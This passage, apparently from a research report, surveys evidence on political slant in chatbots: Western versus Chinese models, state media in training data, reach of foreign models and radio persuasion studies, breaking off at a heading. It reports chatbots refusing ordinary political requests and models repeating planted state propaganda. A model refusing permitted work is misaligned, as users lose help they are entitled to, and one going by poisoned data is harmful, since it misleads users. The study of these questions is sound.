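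*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) asked models to write about 212 political issues, using 3,916 request templates such as "write a blog about". Both the issues and the templates came from real conversations. On 180 of the issues, at least half of GPT-4o-mini's texts took the same stance, and on 111 of those the stance was for or against rather than neutral. Some of this is unsurprising, since the issues include murder and fascism. But on 20 issues for which the study had American polling, all eight models tested were much closer to Democratic voters than to Republican ones. The models date from 2024, but the requests are probably closer to what people type than those in the other tests.

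Researchers can also have supporters of both American parties rate models' answers. Westwood and colleagues found in 2025 that users see models as left-leaning. Such ratings depend on who gives them, and an answer that seems left-wing in Texas may be ordinary in Sweden.

### The Swiss ballots

In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) tested the same models in two ways and got different results. The first test was Smartvote, a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views. Its 75 questions cover proposals such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Barmettler asked 66 models from five countries these questions in German and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

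Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 proposals on which the Swiss voted between March 2021 and March 2026, and asked for a yes or a no. Google's Gemini refused almost every time, which left eight. These models had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on Smartvote, but on the real ballots they agreed with Die Mitte more, by 22 points. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it would answer on the ballots.

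Barmettler favours the explanation that models endorse progressive aims in general but become cautious when a specific bill has costs. Left-wing parties in Switzerland recommend change more often than other parties do, so a model that rejects more proposals ends up closer to the centre-right, even if its answers don't depend on whether a proposal is left-wing or right-wing. Grok and the French model Mistral fit this explanation closely. Grok answered yes to only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral to 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

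The change of format accounts for some of the difference, because Smartvote allows "rather yes" and a ballot doesn't. The models' memory of past results may account for more of it. GPT-5.4 matched the actual result on 98% of the ballots, and news coverage of those results was probably in its training data. Remembering the results could explain the move to the centre, because Swiss centre parties are usually on the winning side, though Barmettler argues that it wouldn't. Models matched the results about as often on votes held after their release, which is evidence against the memory explanation, but the two models with the clearest figures had only eight such votes each.

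The Swiss study covers only one country and eight models, so it doesn't overturn the many findings of a left lean. But it suggests that the lean is mostly about principles and is a poor guide to how ChatGPT would answer someone who asked how to vote on a particular bill.

### How the defaults compare with opinion abroad

Left and right on an American scale mean little to a user in Bulgaria, so some researchers compare models directly with what people in different countries think. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put questions from the European Social Survey to ten recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. They compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. For each person p, model m and question they calculated

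A = 1 − |a(p) − a(m)| / R

where a is the answer chosen and R is the number of possible answers. On a question with five options, a model one step away from the person scores 0.8.

Averaged over all questions and models, Swedes scored highest and Bulgarians lowest, with a gap of 0.09, or about one step on a scale from 0 to 10. Richer, better educated and less religious people were also closer to the models, and Muslims were the furthest away of any social group. Differences in the make-up of the populations don't explain the national gaps, which hardly changed when Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country to have the same mix of education, income, religion and so on.

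The pattern was similar across models, including the Chinese ones. DeepSeek V4 scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.58 for GPT-5.5 and 0.75 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Claude's lead is partly an artefact, because the model tends to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's position.

Writing to a model in another language doesn't seem to bring its answers much closer to the views of people who speak that language. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked three American models and Qwen 101 questions from the World Values Survey in seven languages. Changing the language moved the answers by 0.11 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it brought them almost no closer to those speakers' views, and Qwen's answers moved slightly away. Stating the user's country brought the American models' answers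 a little closer than changing the language did. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) had earlier found, in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, that language could steer models considerably towards a country's opinions. Wedgwood and colleagues tested newer models, so their result is probably the better guide to current ones.

The slant gap compares a model with the source a user would otherwise use, so it can differ from the model's distance from public opinion. If a Bulgarian ChatGPT user would otherwise use DeepSeek, which expresses much the same liberal values, the gap on questions about those values is small. It is larger if the alternative is a conservative Bulgarian newspaper.

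### State media in the training data

A model can also pick up a foreign government's slant without its developer intending it. Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this process through six studies in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026).

They began with CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. They compared its roughly 190 million Chinese documents with news articles scripted by the Chinese state and articles from an official app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, overlapped so heavily with these articles that one text had probably been copied from the other, or both from a third. Among documents mentioning particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites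 would still collect most of the matching documents.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues gave their models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated writing and checked whether the models produced the rest. GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and nearly 10% of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for common phrases from the Chinese web. This is good evidence that the training data included such writing, but not that it changed the models' answers.

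To test whether state media changes a model's answers, the researchers gave extra training to Meta's Llama 2, which had seen very little of it from China. They trained one version on scripted news, another on state-controlled but unscripted news on similar topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other texts had weaker effects. The original model's answer to one question was that China is autocratic, but after 64,000 scripted articles its answer was that China is a democracy. This experiment is the one step that shows state media causing a change in answers, because the researchers controlled what each version was trained on. The effect may differ in size in commercial models, because Llama 2 is small and old and received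 the articles late in its training, when new text probably has the most influence.

With commercial models, the researchers could vary only the language of the question. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, translated so that they couldn't tell which had originally been in Chinese. On questions about China, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75% of the time. On other questions the figure was 53%, close to guessing. When an AI model judged the answers about China, the figure ranged from 69% for Claude Sonnet to 88% for Claude Opus, and questions from real users gave similar results. The language of the question causes this difference, since nothing else about the question changed. The role of state media remains an inference, because Chinese text written without official involvement may also be more favourable to China.

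The last study is purely correlational and covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Where the press was less free, GPT and Claude models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English. Countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, so press control may not fully explain this pattern. But the pattern held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language, and it was specific to questions about the country itself.

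Chinese text therefore gives American models some pro-China slant, but Chinese models have far more. When Waight and colleagues compared answers in Chinese, DeepSeek's R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions. These percentages measure how often one answer was more favourable than the other, not by how much.

### False claims from foreign governments

Governments may also plant false claims for chatbots to find. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes Pravda, a network of 150 sites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. Researchers had warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots.

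NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test from the summer of 2026 with fairly reassuring results. NPR and NewsGuard wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. They put these to the six chatbots most used in the United States, all with web access. An answer succeeded only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. About three quarters of the answers met this standard. For example, all six chatbots rejected the premise of a question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled.

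NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines, which many users would likely use instead. The chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, and the AI summaries above those results did so most often. A user who switches from a search engine to a chatbot therefore probably ends up slightly better informed on this kind of question.

The test was small and only in English, and Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports much worse results. The company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, and 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. That standard is very strict, since one weak source could be enough to fail an answer. A more useful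 figure is that about 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. These results are compatible with those of the earlier test, because a chatbot can reject a well-known hoax and still get a detail wrong.

### Refusals, falsehoods and official framing compared

NewsGuard also tested Chinese and Western chatbots on the same ten pro-China falsehoods. Lin and Blachez (2026) report in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk them 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. Most of that gap comes from refusals. Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) gives refusal rates of 24% for the Chinese chatbots and 0.5% for the Western ones. Excluding refusals, the failure rates are about 38% and 24%, so the gap shrinks from 29 points to about 14.

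Western models also refuse political requests, but not the same ones as Chinese models. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes a test by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions. The Board sent requests from Australia to ten models, nearly all American, asking them to write criticism of various governments. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict political speech, such as China and Thailand, and 14% of requests about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote every protest flyer requested against Donald Trump and none of those requested against Xi Jinping. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing, so whether a model refuses depends more on the model than on the country it comes from.

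Some Western models repeat pro-China falsehoods about as often as DeepSeek does. In an earlier NewsGuard audit, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) found that DeepSeek repeated false pro-China claims 40% of the time across English and Mandarin. Mistral and the American assistant You.com did so 38% of the time, and ChatGPT 13%. Omissions are harder to compare because the audits test for facts that Beijing suppresses and would miss anything American models leave out about the United States.

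Western models also use the Chinese government's framing, especially in Mandarin. Lin and Blachez tested 11 chatbots, ten of them Western, and found stock phrases from Chinese state media in 7% of the English answers and 18% of the Mandarin ones. Pi, an American chatbot, responded to one request in Mandarin by calling Taiwan "an inalienable part of China", the exact phrase DeepSeek used in an answer to Hong Kong Free Press. But Ozerov's ranking of 25 models suggests that Chinese models use this framing far more consistently.

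### Where the slant gap is wide and where it is narrow

| Topic | Gap between Chinese and Western models | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| China's leaders and political system | Large | DeepSeek's R1 more favourable than GPT-4o on 99% of questions (Waight and colleagues) |
| Xinjiang, Tiananmen and similar topics | Large | 17–41% of Chinese models' answers balanced, against 70% for Claude and 92% for Mistral Small (Aleph Alpha) |
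| Taiwan | Large on its status, smaller on news about it | DeepSeek asserts Beijing's claim and ChatGPT calls the matter contested, but Western chatbots also repeat false stories |
| Democracy and the power of the state | Probably moderate | Chinese models more favourable to centralised government (Buyl and colleagues) |
| Religion, gender and family | Small | DeepSeek's closeness to European opinion falls between GPT's and Claude's (Wightman and colleagues) |
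| Taxes, welfare and climate | Small | Country of origin doesn't predict a model's position on Smartvote (Barmettler) |

There is positive evidence that the gaps are small, not just a failure to find a difference. The 66 models in the Swiss study differed less among themselves than members of parliament did within four of the six parties. Barmettler tested each model's overall position rather than each topic, so opposite differences on taxes and climate could have cancelled out. But Röttger and colleagues compared models issue by issue and found that Qwen's stances were very similar to those of Llama and GPT-4o-mini on the vast majority of issues.

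Chinese models share the outlook of American Democrats, perhaps partly because developers everywhere train on similar text. Ceron and colleagues ran a left-right classifier over English training data and found that most of it leaned left (*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, 2026). Barmettler puts more weight on the later stage, when developers train a model to be helpful and harmless, because models start near the political centre and move left during it. China's rules don't seem to counter this lean on topics such as a Swiss minimum wage, which regulators checking answers about separatism and the Party have little reason to care about.

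Western models also do badly on Taiwan. In the NewsGuard audit, 11 mostly Western chatbots failed to reject false claims about Taiwan 35% of the time, compared with 20% for false claims about the West. Lin and Blachez think this is because few international outlets cover Taiwanese local news, so Chinese state media supplies much of what the chatbots find. A Taiwanese user who switches from DeepSeek to a Western chatbot would get a different answer about Taiwan's status but might still hear some of the same false stories about its president.

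### Whether both sides export values

A religious person in Bulgaria could reasonably object to both American and Chinese models. Their answers about family and gender are closer to the views of educated Swedes than to those of the person's neighbours, and nobody in Bulgaria chose this. Because there is no agreed neutral point, the companies can't defend their models simply by calling them unbiased. On this view, Western critics notice the values that China exports but overlook those that the United States exports.

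The usual reply is that censorship required by law differs in kind from a lean that emerges in training. A Chinese company that stopped censoring its chatbot could lose the right to offer it in China, so its competitors can't win customers there by being franker. Western companies can change course when critics complain. After NPR shared its results, for example, Microsoft's search no longer showed summaries for the questions it had got wrong. Censorship also hides facts, whereas a lean mostly affects which values an answer favours. Readers who could object to an argument for a minimum wage would not notice that an answer had left out a protest they had never heard of.

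The distinction is not that clear-cut. Some Western slants are deliberate, or at least result from someone's decision. Musk's company xAI, for instance, has acknowledged that a change to Grok steered it towards a particular political topic. American models also reproduce some foreign censorship, both through their training text and by refusing to criticise foreign rulers. In the Oversight Board's test, Gemini 3 Pro refused requests about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, and its reasoning cited laws against insulting the monarch, although the requests came from Australia.

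The reply is convincing about facts but much less so about values. Outside China, censorship is also easier to get around than a shared outlook. A user in Nairobi who suspects DeepSeek of leaving out something about Xinjiang can ask ChatGPT in a few seconds. But users who dislike the liberal outlook that the models share have almost no alternative, since even Grok was in the same narrow cluster on the Swiss questionnaire.

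## How much of this output reaches users abroad

The number of people who get a slanted answer depends on how many use the foreign chatbot, how often they ask it about politics, and how often those questions concern topics on which its answers differ much from the alternative's. There are reasonable figures for the number of users, patchy ones for how often they ask about politics, and almost none for how often they ask about those topics.

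### How many people use a foreign chatbot

Microsoft publishes the widest set of estimates. It scales up anonymised usage data from its own platforms to account for other devices, internet access and population. In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The rate was 28.8% in the richer Global North and 16.2% in the Global South. Surveys can give much higher numbers. Microsoft estimates the US rate at 33.0%, but about half of American adults reported using chatbots in a Pew Research Center survey cited in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

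These figures cover all AI products together. The best source on a single foreign chatbot is Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), which estimates DeepSeek's market share in the second half of 2025. Its share was highest in China (89%), followed by Belarus (56%), Cuba (49%) and Russia (43%). Euronews (2026) also reports that it did well in Syria, Iran, Ethiopia, Zimbabwe and Uganda. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek usage was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. Usage remained low in Europe and North America, and minimal in South Korea and Israel.

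DeepSeek is free, and several of these countries restrict American services or have trouble getting them. ClickOrlando (2026) reports that it is also often the default chatbot on phones from Chinese companies such as Huawei. People who got DeepSeek with their phone are less likely to have chosen it out of sympathy for China than people who installed it themselves, so they may be a better group for testing whether it shifts users' political views.

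Multiplying DeepSeek's market share by the share of people who use AI at all gives an estimate of how many people use DeepSeek. If Belarusians used AI at the Global South's average rate for late 2025 (14.1%), about 8% of working-age Belarusians would have been using DeepSeek. The true figure is probably lower, because ClickOrlando notes that AI adoption in Belarus and Cuba is low. In a country with France's rate of AI use (44%) and a DeepSeek share of 5%, the figure would be about 2%. Both estimates are rough because many people use more than one chatbot.

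The data are least reliable in some of the places where DeepSeek has its largest share of users. Microsoft's coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). The DeepSeek shares are also a year old, and its downloads have fallen steeply. Microsoft's next report, *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), doesn't break usage down by chatbot.

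Microsoft gives national shares for DeepSeek but not for ChatGPT or Gemini, so the reach of American models mostly has to be inferred from the share DeepSeek doesn't hold. The inference is fairly clear for South Korea, where about 41% of working-age people used AI in the second quarter of 2026 and few of them seem to use DeepSeek. South Korea also has more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any country except the United States. In a country with France's usage rate, American chatbots could easily have nearly twenty times as many users as DeepSeek.

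DeepSeek's defaults may make little difference in the countries where it is most popular. A Belarusian who can't easily get ChatGPT might otherwise rely on state television or a Russian search engine. DeepSeek's answers about Ukraine might be no more slanted than those sources, and could be less slanted on some questions. Ethiopia and Uganda are probably better places to study the effect of the defaults, because more people there can choose between DeepSeek and an American chatbot.

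### How often people ask about politics

People talk to chatbots about politics much less than the attention to political bias suggests. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, a newsletter's analysis of conversations Anthropic sampled in April and May 2026, found that politics made up about 0.5% of Claude conversations in the United States. Politics ranked 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing, while homework made up more than 3.5% of conversations.

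The share of conversations about politics rises when there is an election. In eight states that held primaries in May, it rose from about 0.4% in April to 0.5% in May, while it barely changed in 22 states that voted later. Free Systems estimates that a primary raises the share by about 20%, and expected it to reach around 0.7% for the November midterms. An international crisis might have a similar effect, so an average from a quiet year could understate how many people would ask about Taiwan during a crisis there.

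This is good data of its kind because it records what people did rather than what they told a pollster. But it covers only one chatbot in one country. Readers of Free Systems' analysis pointed out that Claude's users may be more politically engaged than typical voters, and that a share of conversations isn't a share of people, since one enthusiast can start dozens. The category is also narrow, because Anthropic's data treats geopolitics as a separate topic, and a question about Taiwan's status could easily be counted there.

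Surveys count people instead, and give larger numbers. Across 48 countries and territories, the share of people who use a chatbot for news each week rose from 7% to 10%, according to the University of Oxford's summary of the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026. The survey of almost 100,000 people was conducted online, so it leaves out those without internet access. Press Gazette reports no rise in Britain or the United States.

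*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (CaucusAI, 2026) reports a May 2026 Change Research survey that asked 1,892 registered US voters how they would learn about candidates. 15% thought they were likely to use a chatbot, and 58% thought it very unlikely. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports a survey of 5,273 people, which found that 8% of American adults were using chatbots for information about the elections by mid-October. The surveys used different samples and questions, so the lower October figure doesn't show that voters changed their plans, but it deserves more weight because it measures actual use. If about half of adults use chatbots, roughly one user in six had consulted one about the elections.

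This fits with politics being only 0.5% of conversations. Someone who has ten conversations a week with a chatbot has 520 a year, and at that rate two or three of them would be about politics. Many people could therefore each ask about politics a few times a year while it remains a small share of chatbot use.

In the Change Research poll, 21% of voters under 35 expected to use a chatbot, compared with 8% of those over 65. Among voters who hadn't decided which party to support for Congress, the figure was only 9%, compared with 15% of Democratic voters and 17% of Republican voters. If undecided voters are the easiest to persuade, the average user who asks about an election is somewhat harder to persuade than the average voter.

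Users mostly ask for information. Nearly half of the political conversations with Claude produced an explanation, more than a fifth produced an analysis or summary, and only 3% ended in advice. A model's slant will therefore usually reach people through the facts an answer includes or leaves out, and few of them will check those facts. According to the Digital News Report, as cited by The Decoder, 44% of people who get news from AI trust it, and only 4% regularly click through to the original sources.

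Far more people may get AI answers about politics through search than through chatbots. In the Change Research poll, 62% of voters planned to use Google Search to learn about candidates, and Google often puts an AI summary above its results. Google is a foreign company almost everywhere, so these summaries could be the most common way for much of the world to encounter an American model's defaults. The poll's respondents didn't know how many of their searches would produce a summary, and CaucusAI includes no figure for this either.

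### How often the question falls where answers differ

Most political questions are probably about the user's own country, and a Kenyan who asks DeepSeek about a tax bill gets an answer much like ChatGPT's. Estimating reach would require knowing how many of DeepSeek's conversations in Kenya touch on subjects where the two models' answers differ widely, such as Xinjiang or the status of Taiwan. There seems to be no public figure for this in any country, and Free Systems' analysis doesn't include one for Claude.

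A calculation can still show how much the estimate depends on the missing number. The table assumes that users have ten conversations a week, that 0.5% of these are political, and that 5% of the political ones are about a subject with a wide gap. The 0.5% comes from Americans using Claude, and the other two figures are invented.

| | High DeepSeek share | Low DeepSeek share |
|---|---|---|
| Working-age people who use AI | 14.1% (Global South average) | 44% (France's rate) |
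| DeepSeek's market share | 56% (as in Belarus) | 5% |
| Working-age people who use DeepSeek | 7.9% | 2.2% |
| Political conversations per user per year | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Of these, on a subject with a wide gap | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Working-age people who ask such a question in a year | at most 1.0% | at most 0.3% |

The last row is an upper limit given these assumptions, because some people will ask more than once. If 1% of political questions were about those subjects instead of 5%, the result for the first country would be 0.2%, and if 20% were, it would be about 4%. So even in a country where DeepSeek leads the market, probably no more than a few percent of people ask it about Taiwan or Xinjiang in a given year. The share would be higher in a country with a large Chinese diaspora or a dispute with Beijing.

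The same calculation is harder for American models. They differ most from conservative local opinion on subjects such as religion, gender and family, which people often raise without thinking of them as politics. A Bulgarian who asks ChatGPT how to deal with a daughter who refuses to go to church would probably not be counted as a political user. American chatbots have many more users than DeepSeek in most countries, and family problems come up more often than Xinjiang, so the American models' built-in values must reach far more people, though again nobody has published a count.

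### Chinese models inside local products

The figures so far leave out people who use a Chinese model under another name. The best account of this indirect use is *Guided Intelligence*, which Colville and colleagues wrote for the China Media Project with funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. In the first half of 2025, 39% of modified models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, were built on a version of Alibaba's Qwen. One small version, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had more than 9.5 million downloads in October and November 2025. Developers built over 2,800 models on it, including a legal research platform in Brazil and a chatbot for Ugandan languages. Start-ups in Kenya and Nigeria also use Chinese models.

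These numbers show clearly that developers like Chinese models, but not how many people use the products built on them. A single download might serve a million customers or only the student who is experimenting with it. Many of the products are also for narrow tasks. Abeja, a Japanese company that builds on Qwen, aims at factories and offices, where few people will ask about political topics such as Tibet. These products may well have many users but very few political conversations.

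NurAI, which runs on DeepSeek, is more worrying because its Muslim users have a reason to care about the treatment of the Uyghurs, one of Beijing's most sensitive subjects. Malaysians have protested outside the Chinese embassy in support of the Uyghurs. When Colville and colleagues asked NurAI about human rights in Xinjiang, it gave Beijing's official line, and its answers in Malay and Indonesian about China's international reputation contained only positives. When they asked in English about the history of Taiwan "as its own country", it gave balanced information, but when they misspelled "its" as "it's", it answered that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. The local developers had apparently hidden DeepSeek's default position without removing it.

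Abeja's model had the same weakness. Asked in Japanese about Xinjiang, it once described itself as a product of Alibaba Cloud and "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, some Chinese and some that had built on Chinese models, and found official guidance in all ten. Their study was qualitative and made only a few attempts per question, so it shows that the defaults can survive but not how often users would encounter them.

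Developers have little reason to look for such defaults. Retraining is expensive, and few of them know enough about China to notice what is missing. The EU's AI Act may also discourage retraining, because a company that substantially retrains a model takes on the heavier duties of a provider, while one that only deploys it does not. The act also requires companies to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, but not which one.

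Some of the slant that reaches users by this route is domestic. Indian companies built models on DeepSeek that refused to answer questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record. A university in the United Arab Emirates built a model on Qwen that described abuses in Emirati-run prisons in Yemen when asked in English, but called the same information unreliable when asked in Arabic. An Emirati user gets answers with both foreign and domestic slant, so counting all of it as Chinese influence would be a mistake.

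How much of the original default survives depends heavily on what the developer did to the model. Distilled models may lose nearly all of it. Albergotti reports on a test by CTGT, a San Francisco company that distilled a model from DeepSeek V4 Flash for financial work. CTGT used 152 pairs of prompts, each made up of a question about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. AI models from four American companies judged the answers. The DeepSeek model refused questions on sensitive subjects or whitewashed its answers, and the distilled model did not inherit this behavior.

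CTGT's result is reassuring, but it covers only one pair of models, and the company didn't establish why the censorship failed to carry over. A model that learns mainly from answers about options pricing may see few censored answers. If so, a general-purpose chatbot distilled from DeepSeek's answers, including those on history and politics, could still inherit the censorship.

Versions that no longer refuse questions are a much less reliable cure. Volunteers publish these "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models, and people sometimes assume that they are free of political bias too. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, tested this on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and on Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, a model from the American company Nvidia, comparing each original with its uncensored version. The models answered yes or no to pairs of statements, of which one matched Taiwan's constitutional position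 and the other Beijing's. For each pair Ko calculated

d = P(yes to Taiwan's statement) − P(yes to Beijing's statement)

and averaged the results, so that a model's score runs from −1 (Beijing's position) to +1 (Taiwan's).

The uncensored Qwen answered every question about the 1989 protests, and its scores were 0.21 to 0.34 higher than the original's. But it still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, whether the question was in English, Traditional Chinese or Simplified Chinese. It also used Beijing's official names for the events of 1989 without attributing them. This could make the uncensored version more persuasive than the original, because users get a fluent answer in official vocabulary instead of a refusal, and from a model they believe is uncensored.

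Avoiding Chinese models doesn't fully solve the problem. When Ko asked Nvidia's original model in Simplified characters whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, the probability of a yes was 0.91, compared with 0.06 in Traditional characters and 0.03 in English. Web text may be part of the reason, since Ko found that text about Taiwan uses Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often in Simplified characters as in Traditional ones. Nvidia also lists data generated with Chinese models among its training material, but Ko couldn't determine whether that mattered.

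Ko's study covers only two models, both heavily compressed to run on a personal computer, so the exact scores may not hold for the larger versions that companies deploy. But it does show that the default is easy to override, since a four-sentence system prompt moved the uncensored Qwen's score to between +0.93 and +0.97. A Taiwanese company would have an obvious reason to write such a prompt, but the makers of a Brazilian legal tool probably wouldn't think of it.

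### Official wording in ordinary tasks

People can also pick up a government's vocabulary from a translation, a summary or help with schoolwork, without asking about politics. Figures for political conversations do not include this exposure.

Models have added such wording unprompted in several cases. According to CEPA, a think tank, when the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service asked DeepSeek about Russian troops' murder of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, DeepSeek added that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue". Colville and colleagues asked the online version of Kimi K2 Thinking six times to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Each time, its top suggestion was a study tour of southern Xinjiang run partly by a Beijing university that has worked with the Xinjiang authorities on publicity abroad. When asked for Tibetan or Taiwanese programmes, it suggested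 several international options.

Homework offers a way to guess how common incidental exposure is. It accounts for at least 3.5% of American conversations with Claude, seven times the share of politics. If 1% of those homework conversations concerned China or Taiwan (also an invented figure), they would make up at least 0.035% of all conversations. Under the table's assumptions, political questions on wide-gap subjects make up 0.025%. Incidental exposure could therefore be as common as direct exposure, at least among users still at school.

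But each such exposure is probably much weaker than an answer about Taiwan's status, which may contain a whole argument. An essay on rice farming that calls Taiwan a province contains only one loaded word. The answers CEIAS got on food, geography and education were mostly free of official wording, which suggests that such wording is rare in most schoolwork. But CEIAS asked direct questions, and the results might differ for translations and summaries. Counting official terms in a large sample of ordinary translations and summaries would show how common they are, and would be fairly easy to do.

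## What foreign radio and television did to votes and attitudes

Many foreign radio and television broadcasts reached some towns and missed others nearby, so researchers can compare how people voted after years of ordinary listening or viewing with how similar people voted without it. Chatbots are too new to have a comparable record. The broadcasting studies show how large an effect a slanted foreign source can have, and that audiences sometimes move in the opposite direction from the one the broadcaster would want.

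### How the signal studies work

Researchers calculate the signal's strength in every village or district from the terrain and the location and power of each transmitter, then test whether votes or attitudes vary with it. Villages near a border differ from villages far away in more than their radio reception. One way to account for this is to also calculate how strong the signal would be if nothing blocked it. If two villages have the same unobstructed signal but different actual reception, the terrain explains the difference.

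The comparison is fair only if reception is unrelated to everything else that shapes people's politics and affects their politics only by letting them hear or watch the station. People also must not have moved to get a better signal. Researchers can't prove that these conditions hold, but they can look for evidence against them.

East Germany passes these checks fairly well. Most of the country could watch West German television, but most of the south-eastern district of Dresden could not. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) compared Dresden with seven other districts on 24 social and economic measures, such as housing and the share of people working in industry, and found no fundamental differences. Dresden had also voted much like the other districts in 1946, before television arrived. Few people can have moved to get West German television, because housing was very scarce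 and East Germans moved to another county only about once in a lifetime.

The effect of television was harder to isolate in Russia in 1999. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) studied NTV, the only national television channel independent of the government. Districts with good NTV reception had, on average, more than twice the population of other districts, and they had already given liberal parties more votes in 1995, when hardly anyone watched NTV. A simple comparison would therefore overstate NTV's effect on the vote. To reduce this problem, Enikolopov and colleagues compared districts within the same region. They also checked whether reception in 1999 predicted how people said they had voted in 1995, which would have suggested that the districts still differed for reasons other than NTV. They found no clear relationship, but the check used only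 552 survey responses and could have missed a sizeable difference. For the pro-government party of 1995, the estimate was 9 points with a standard error of 13.

### Serbian radio in Croatia

Only 16 of the 139 Croatian villages that DellaVigna and colleagues visited could receive Serbian public radio. In the 2007 parliamentary election, twelve years after the war between Serbs and Croats ended, reception raised the vote for extreme Croatian nationalist parties by 2.6 percentage points, from a base of 7%, as listeners moved against the broadcaster's side. Moderate nationalists lost votes, and the Social Democrats, the major party least hostile to Serbia, may have gained some, so the electorate probably became more divided as well as more nationalist.

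The researchers also looked for graffiti hostile to Serbs, such as "Kill a Serb", and found it in the centres of 36 villages. Such graffiti was 35 to 40 percentage points more likely in villages with reception.

The programmes help to explain why. The stations' official mission was to strengthen Serbian national identity, and about 9% of their coverage was about neighbouring countries, mainly the war and its crimes. Some of the music glorified Serbs who had fought in it. To test whether such content could cause hostility, the researchers randomly assigned Croatian students in Vukovar, which Serbs had occupied during the war, to hear one of three recordings. One contained only Croatian news and songs. The other two each included a news item and two songs from a Serbian station, either the independent B92 or nationalist public radio. None of the news items mentioned the conflict, but one of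 the public radio songs was about a Serbian paramilitary commander accused of war crimes.

The students who heard Serbian radio expressed more negative attitudes to Serbs, and the effect was clearly larger for public radio than for B92. Their attitudes to other ethnic groups did not change. This experiment is closer to the question about chatbots than the village data are, because it compares two foreign stations with different slants. Some of the hostility came from hearing any Serbian station, and the rest came from what public radio broadcast. However, the song about the commander could account for much of the difference between the stations, and the students answered straight after listening, so the experiment does not show whether the effect lasted.

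The persuasion rate was about 4.3%. The researchers' calculation starts from a slightly smaller effect on the vote, 2.26 points, which at 56% turnout is about 1.3 extra votes for every 100 registered voters. They divided this by the 31-point increase in listening where the signal was available, and excluded the roughly 6% of registered voters who would have chosen these parties anyway. Using calculated signal strength instead of the hand-held receiver gives 2.7%. Both rates are low compared with the 11.6% for Fox News.

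The weak part of this calculation is the figure for listening, which comes from interviews with 70 people in nine villages. In villages where the researchers' receiver had picked up nothing, 38% of the people interviewed still listened at least sometimes, perhaps in cars or on better radios. The persuasion rate would be nearly 7% if the true difference in listening were 20 points instead of 31, and 3% if it were 45 points.

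The voting result also has weak points. When the analysis controlled for the unobstructed signal, reception measured by hand no longer had a statistically significant effect, although calculated signal strength still did. The effect appeared again in the 2011 election, but there was little sign of it in 2003, which DellaVigna and colleagues attribute to poorer data. Engineers were still repairing transmitters that year, and many refugees voted away from home. The direction of the effect still seems fairly secure, since the votes, graffiti and experiment all show the same direction, but its size could easily be half or double the estimate.

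### Russian television in Ukraine

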